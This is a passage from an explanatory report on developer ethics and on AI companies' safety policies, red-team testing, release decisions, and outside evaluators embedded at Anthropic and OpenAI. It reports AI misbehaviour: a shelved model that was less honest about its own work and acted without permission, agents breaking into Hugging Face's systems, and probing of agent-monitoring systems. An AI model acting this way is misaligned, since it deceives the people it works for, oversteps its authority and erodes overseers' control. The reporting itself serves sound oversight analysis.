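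Engineers did best when their concern was a bug that the company also wanted to fix. When one questioned the accuracy of a crane safety simulation, the company promptly investigated and found a data entry error. Engineers had more trouble changing a feature that somebody had asked for. One whose manager wanted to track employees' phones suggested tracking them only at the work site. The manager acknowledged the privacy problem but rejected the solution as too much work. Another engineer warned that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some homeowners insurance. The client didn't care, and the engineer resigned after a manager threatened to fire them.

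People had almost no hope of resolving concerns about their company's whole business. An engineer at a payday lender said that raising such a concern would have meant asking the founders to shut the company down.

Some engineers got their way by making a business argument. One persuaded managers that the team was too small to identify people in photographs, and they dropped the plan. Others quietly did bad work on purpose, such as building a poor tool for getting past spam filters. An engineer at a hospital software company refused to release a rushed update that might endanger patients, and the managers reconsidered. Resigning sometimes ended a project, but in other cases the company hired a replacement.

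People with savings or no dependants found it easier to object. Some immigrants who lost their jobs would have had to leave the country if they didn't quickly find another. Hostile managers discouraged people from speaking up, but so did friendly ones, because engineers didn't want to upset them.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns and wanted to talk about them, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. A larger survey suggests that regret, at least, is widespread. More than half of 421 developers surveyed in 2024 had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

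One engineer interviewed in 2022 thought that developers had a duty to be difficult about ethics, because they could always find another job and "this work doesn't get done without us". That argument is probably weaker now that AI tools write much of the code. A company that wants to hear objections can make them easier to raise, as one respondent's employer did by letting anyone decline to work on software for military use.

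## Safety policies and red-team requirements at AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a frontier safety policy, a set of rules on what tests and safeguards the company's most capable models need. These rules are much more specific than an ethics code. The companies have sometimes missed their own requirements and sometimes held back a model over safety. Outsiders know far more about what the companies decided than about what their engineers did.

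### From a threshold to a release decision

Suppose a company is training a model that is getting better at biology. Its policy sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model needs extra protection. The threshold might be the ability to help someone with little training make a known biological weapon. The company has to test whether the model has reached that threshold. An engineer on the training team may have to supply copies of the model at agreed stages, including one that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, since refusals would hide the model's abilities. If the engineer then changes the model substantially, the test result may no longer apply.

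When a model reaches the threshold, engineers have to build safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A red team, a group assigned to attack the system, looks for weaknesses, and the engineers fix the ones it finds. The company describes the tests and safeguards in a report, which a named person or body uses to decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Companies usually publish a version of the report as a "system card".

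Some requirements apply before release. Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, that none of its models had reached this threshold.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026. The index reports that even the more complete policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to the release decision, so engineers could run every required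 test without affecting that decision. The grades are the experts' opinions, but anyone can check most of these points against the published policies.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines how Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. People who use a model every day are well placed to judge it, but the sample was small and everyone in it worked for the model's developer.

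### What companies have admitted

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several cases where it had not met the letter of the requirements. It had finished one set of tests three days late. In some other tests, it might have got better performance from the model with standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than a minimal risk.

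The second lapse matters more than the first because a test that underestimates a model's capabilities can pass a model that should have failed, while a test run three days late will usually give the same result. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking for lapses, and a company that has reported none may not have checked.

Microsoft's admission was less voluntary. In 2022 it tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. A joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board was supposed to review such models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times in 2024 that the test had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's technology, but later acknowledged that Bing had run small trials with an early version of GPT-4 before the board reviewed them, and said that the board had approved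 them afterwards. The public accounts don't establish whether the engineers who set up the trial had heard of the board's rule or had assumed that somebody else had dealt with it.

Several companies have released models without the documents that describe their safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies justified the missing document by how they had classified their own model. Neither case shows that engineers skipped a test, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had run the tests while the document was missing.

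Testing can also come too late to protect the company itself. Employees often use a new model widely before customers get it, and a model that can run code may do damage during that time. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside testers had finished before or after this broad internal use. OpenAI said after, another company said before, and a third said only some of the tests, including those on hacking and scheming, had come first. When the institute asked what safety testing companies required for internal use, one said it had no formal requirements, while another said it required the same effort as for a public release. The companies reported this themselves, but they have little reason to invent unflattering answers. In July 2026 the index still recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use.

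A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. There is a serious argument for this, since a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But an engineer can then follow the current policy exactly while the company does less than it once promised, so compliance is a poor measure of safety unless someone also tracks changes to the policy.

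### What staff and testers allege

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported complaints from employees that the company had squeezed the required tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

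In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some staff and outside testers had only days to examine OpenAI's models, down from months. It also reported a complaint that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. In a survey answer that the Future of Life Institute published that July, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. The testers included government institutes in the US and UK, as well as METR and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

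That answer addresses the second complaint, at least for o3, but leaves out how long the testers had. METR reported that it evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. A short test doesn't necessarily break a requirement, because OpenAI's policy set no minimum number of days and automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a team a week. Red-teaming is harder to speed up, since people need time to learn how a model behaves and try new ideas.

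Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web. It dissolved the team after Leike and his co-leader left. When another head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, OpenAI told employees that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. That sounds like an improvement, but it also implies that safety staff had been brought in too late.

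The most informed of these critics is probably David Robinson, who announced his resignation from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Robinson wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, watches for problems and then strengthens the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as models become more capable. One of his examples was a break-in to Hugging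 Face's systems by OpenAI's agents.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

Both statements could be true, since a company can hold back one model and rush the next. A compliance check would also miss Robinson's complaint, which *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) describes as an objection to the culture rather than to a missing rule. Even if OpenAI completed every required test for all 12 launches, he could still be right that the tests were inadequate.

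This kind of testimony is biased, because people satisfied with a company's safety work rarely resign over it or talk to reporters. But several people in different jobs have described the same pressure from launch dates over more than two years, and the Bing case shows that a company's first denial can be wrong. The accounts are therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff often worked under time pressure, but much weaker evidence about how often anyone skipped a required step.

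### Releases that companies held back or changed

The clearest case came a few days before Robinson's essay. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest with users than the previous model about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without asking permission. It sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported OpenAI's confirmation.

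This was an expensive decision, and it shows that test results can stop a launch even when the model is more capable than anything the company sells. It is less clear that the written policy stopped this one. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds mostly concern dangerous abilities, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved, and OpenAI explained the failure by comparing the model with its predecessor. The timing also matters, because OpenAI had just been through a summer of reports about its agents acting without authorisation, and another incident would have done it more harm than usual. Zeff calls the decision rare for a major developer.

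When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached its safety policy's threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Following its policy for that situation, Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its engineers therefore had to build protections against a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying that it needed more safety tests, and released it the following month. A company can withdraw a dangerous online service but can't recall a downloaded model, so OpenAI had more reason than usual to delay.

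Governments can also stop a release. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026 because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The suspension is weak evidence of whether Anthropic had followed its own policy.

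Publicly known cases are a poor guide to how often safety policies work. A company may gain a reputation for caution by announcing that it has held back a model, but it has little reason to announce that a red team found a flaw and an engineer fixed it within days. If the policies work well, such repairs may account for most of their effect.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside testers mostly examined a model before launch, using whatever access the company gave them. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of hacking, deception, laboratory planning and other abilities. Tests of the model alone can show what it does, but not whether the company followed its own procedures.

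In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Under the pledge, reproduced in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), their role would include checking "adherence to safety practices and commitments". *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started.

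EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic says it encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, which makes it hard for Anthropic to use removals to hide an embarrassing finding.

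Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

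The objection about authority is hard to answer. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, and the examiner's employer can punish the bank. The objection about closeness is reasonable too, but METR has not obviously been lenient with Anthropic. METR reports that earlier in 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, and the assessment alarmed some people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

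### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The company announced a narrower arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out most of the terms. Two of the assessors describe their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

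| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, including any that the company's own tests missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
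| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Depending on their task, the assessors can see some of what OpenAI's researchers see, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable.

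The rules about talking to employees are much tighter. NPR reports that Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an employee who contacts it and isn't on an approved list. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

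These limits probably make it much harder to find out whether staff follow the rules. An engineer who skipped a test because of a deadline is unlikely to record the reason in an official report, but may well mention it in a message to a colleague. An assessor who needs the company's permission to talk to staff, and its confirmation before publishing, will probably learn about fewer of these cases. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, but Anthropic protects its own by reserving the right to remove some of them from METR's reports, whereas OpenAI also restricts whom its assessors can talk to.

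The limits may also weaken the assessments that OpenAI did agree to. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. Apollo insisted on the right to explain such limits publicly, so readers should at least be able to tell whether Apollo found no problem or couldn't check for one.

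### Legal duties in California and the European Union

Both companies' decisions to admit these evaluators were voluntary, as is their White House Accord pledge to work with outside auditors. Two sets of laws now make parts of a frontier safety policy a legal duty.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety policy and comply with it. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the model's release date, so a three-week delay like Google's in 2025 could now be illegal for a model the law covers. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law bans false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its policy, and protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. The state's attorney general can seek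 up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, but a lawsuit might force them to disclose internal records.

SB 53 mostly requires companies to follow safety policies they write themselves, so a vague policy creates a vague legal duty. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it had complied because the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Engineers who have to act on a requirement can't be sure what it means when the company and its critics disagree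 about it.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety policy, assess their models throughout development and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the duties in the Act apply either way. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, 3% could be far more than California's $1 million fine.

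### What engineers do day to day

None of these admissions, surveys, resignations and announcements measures engineers' own compliance, such as how often they ran a required test on time, how many of a red team's findings they fixed, or what they did when a test result threatened a launch date. Even the survey of 16 Anthropic employees covered the model's abilities, not whether staff followed the policy. The evidence about ordinary software is much better, because researchers could read the password code that developers submitted, or count how many flaws vendors fixed within Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

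AI companies could publish similar figures without revealing how anyone attacked a model. For each red-team exercise, they could report the number of serious findings, how many of those the engineers had fixed by the release date, and how many fixes still worked when the red team tried again. METR's team at Anthropic is in a good position to check such figures. For every test that the policy required for the last few models, it could look up in the company's records when someone ran the test, on which version of the model, and what the engineers changed afterwards.
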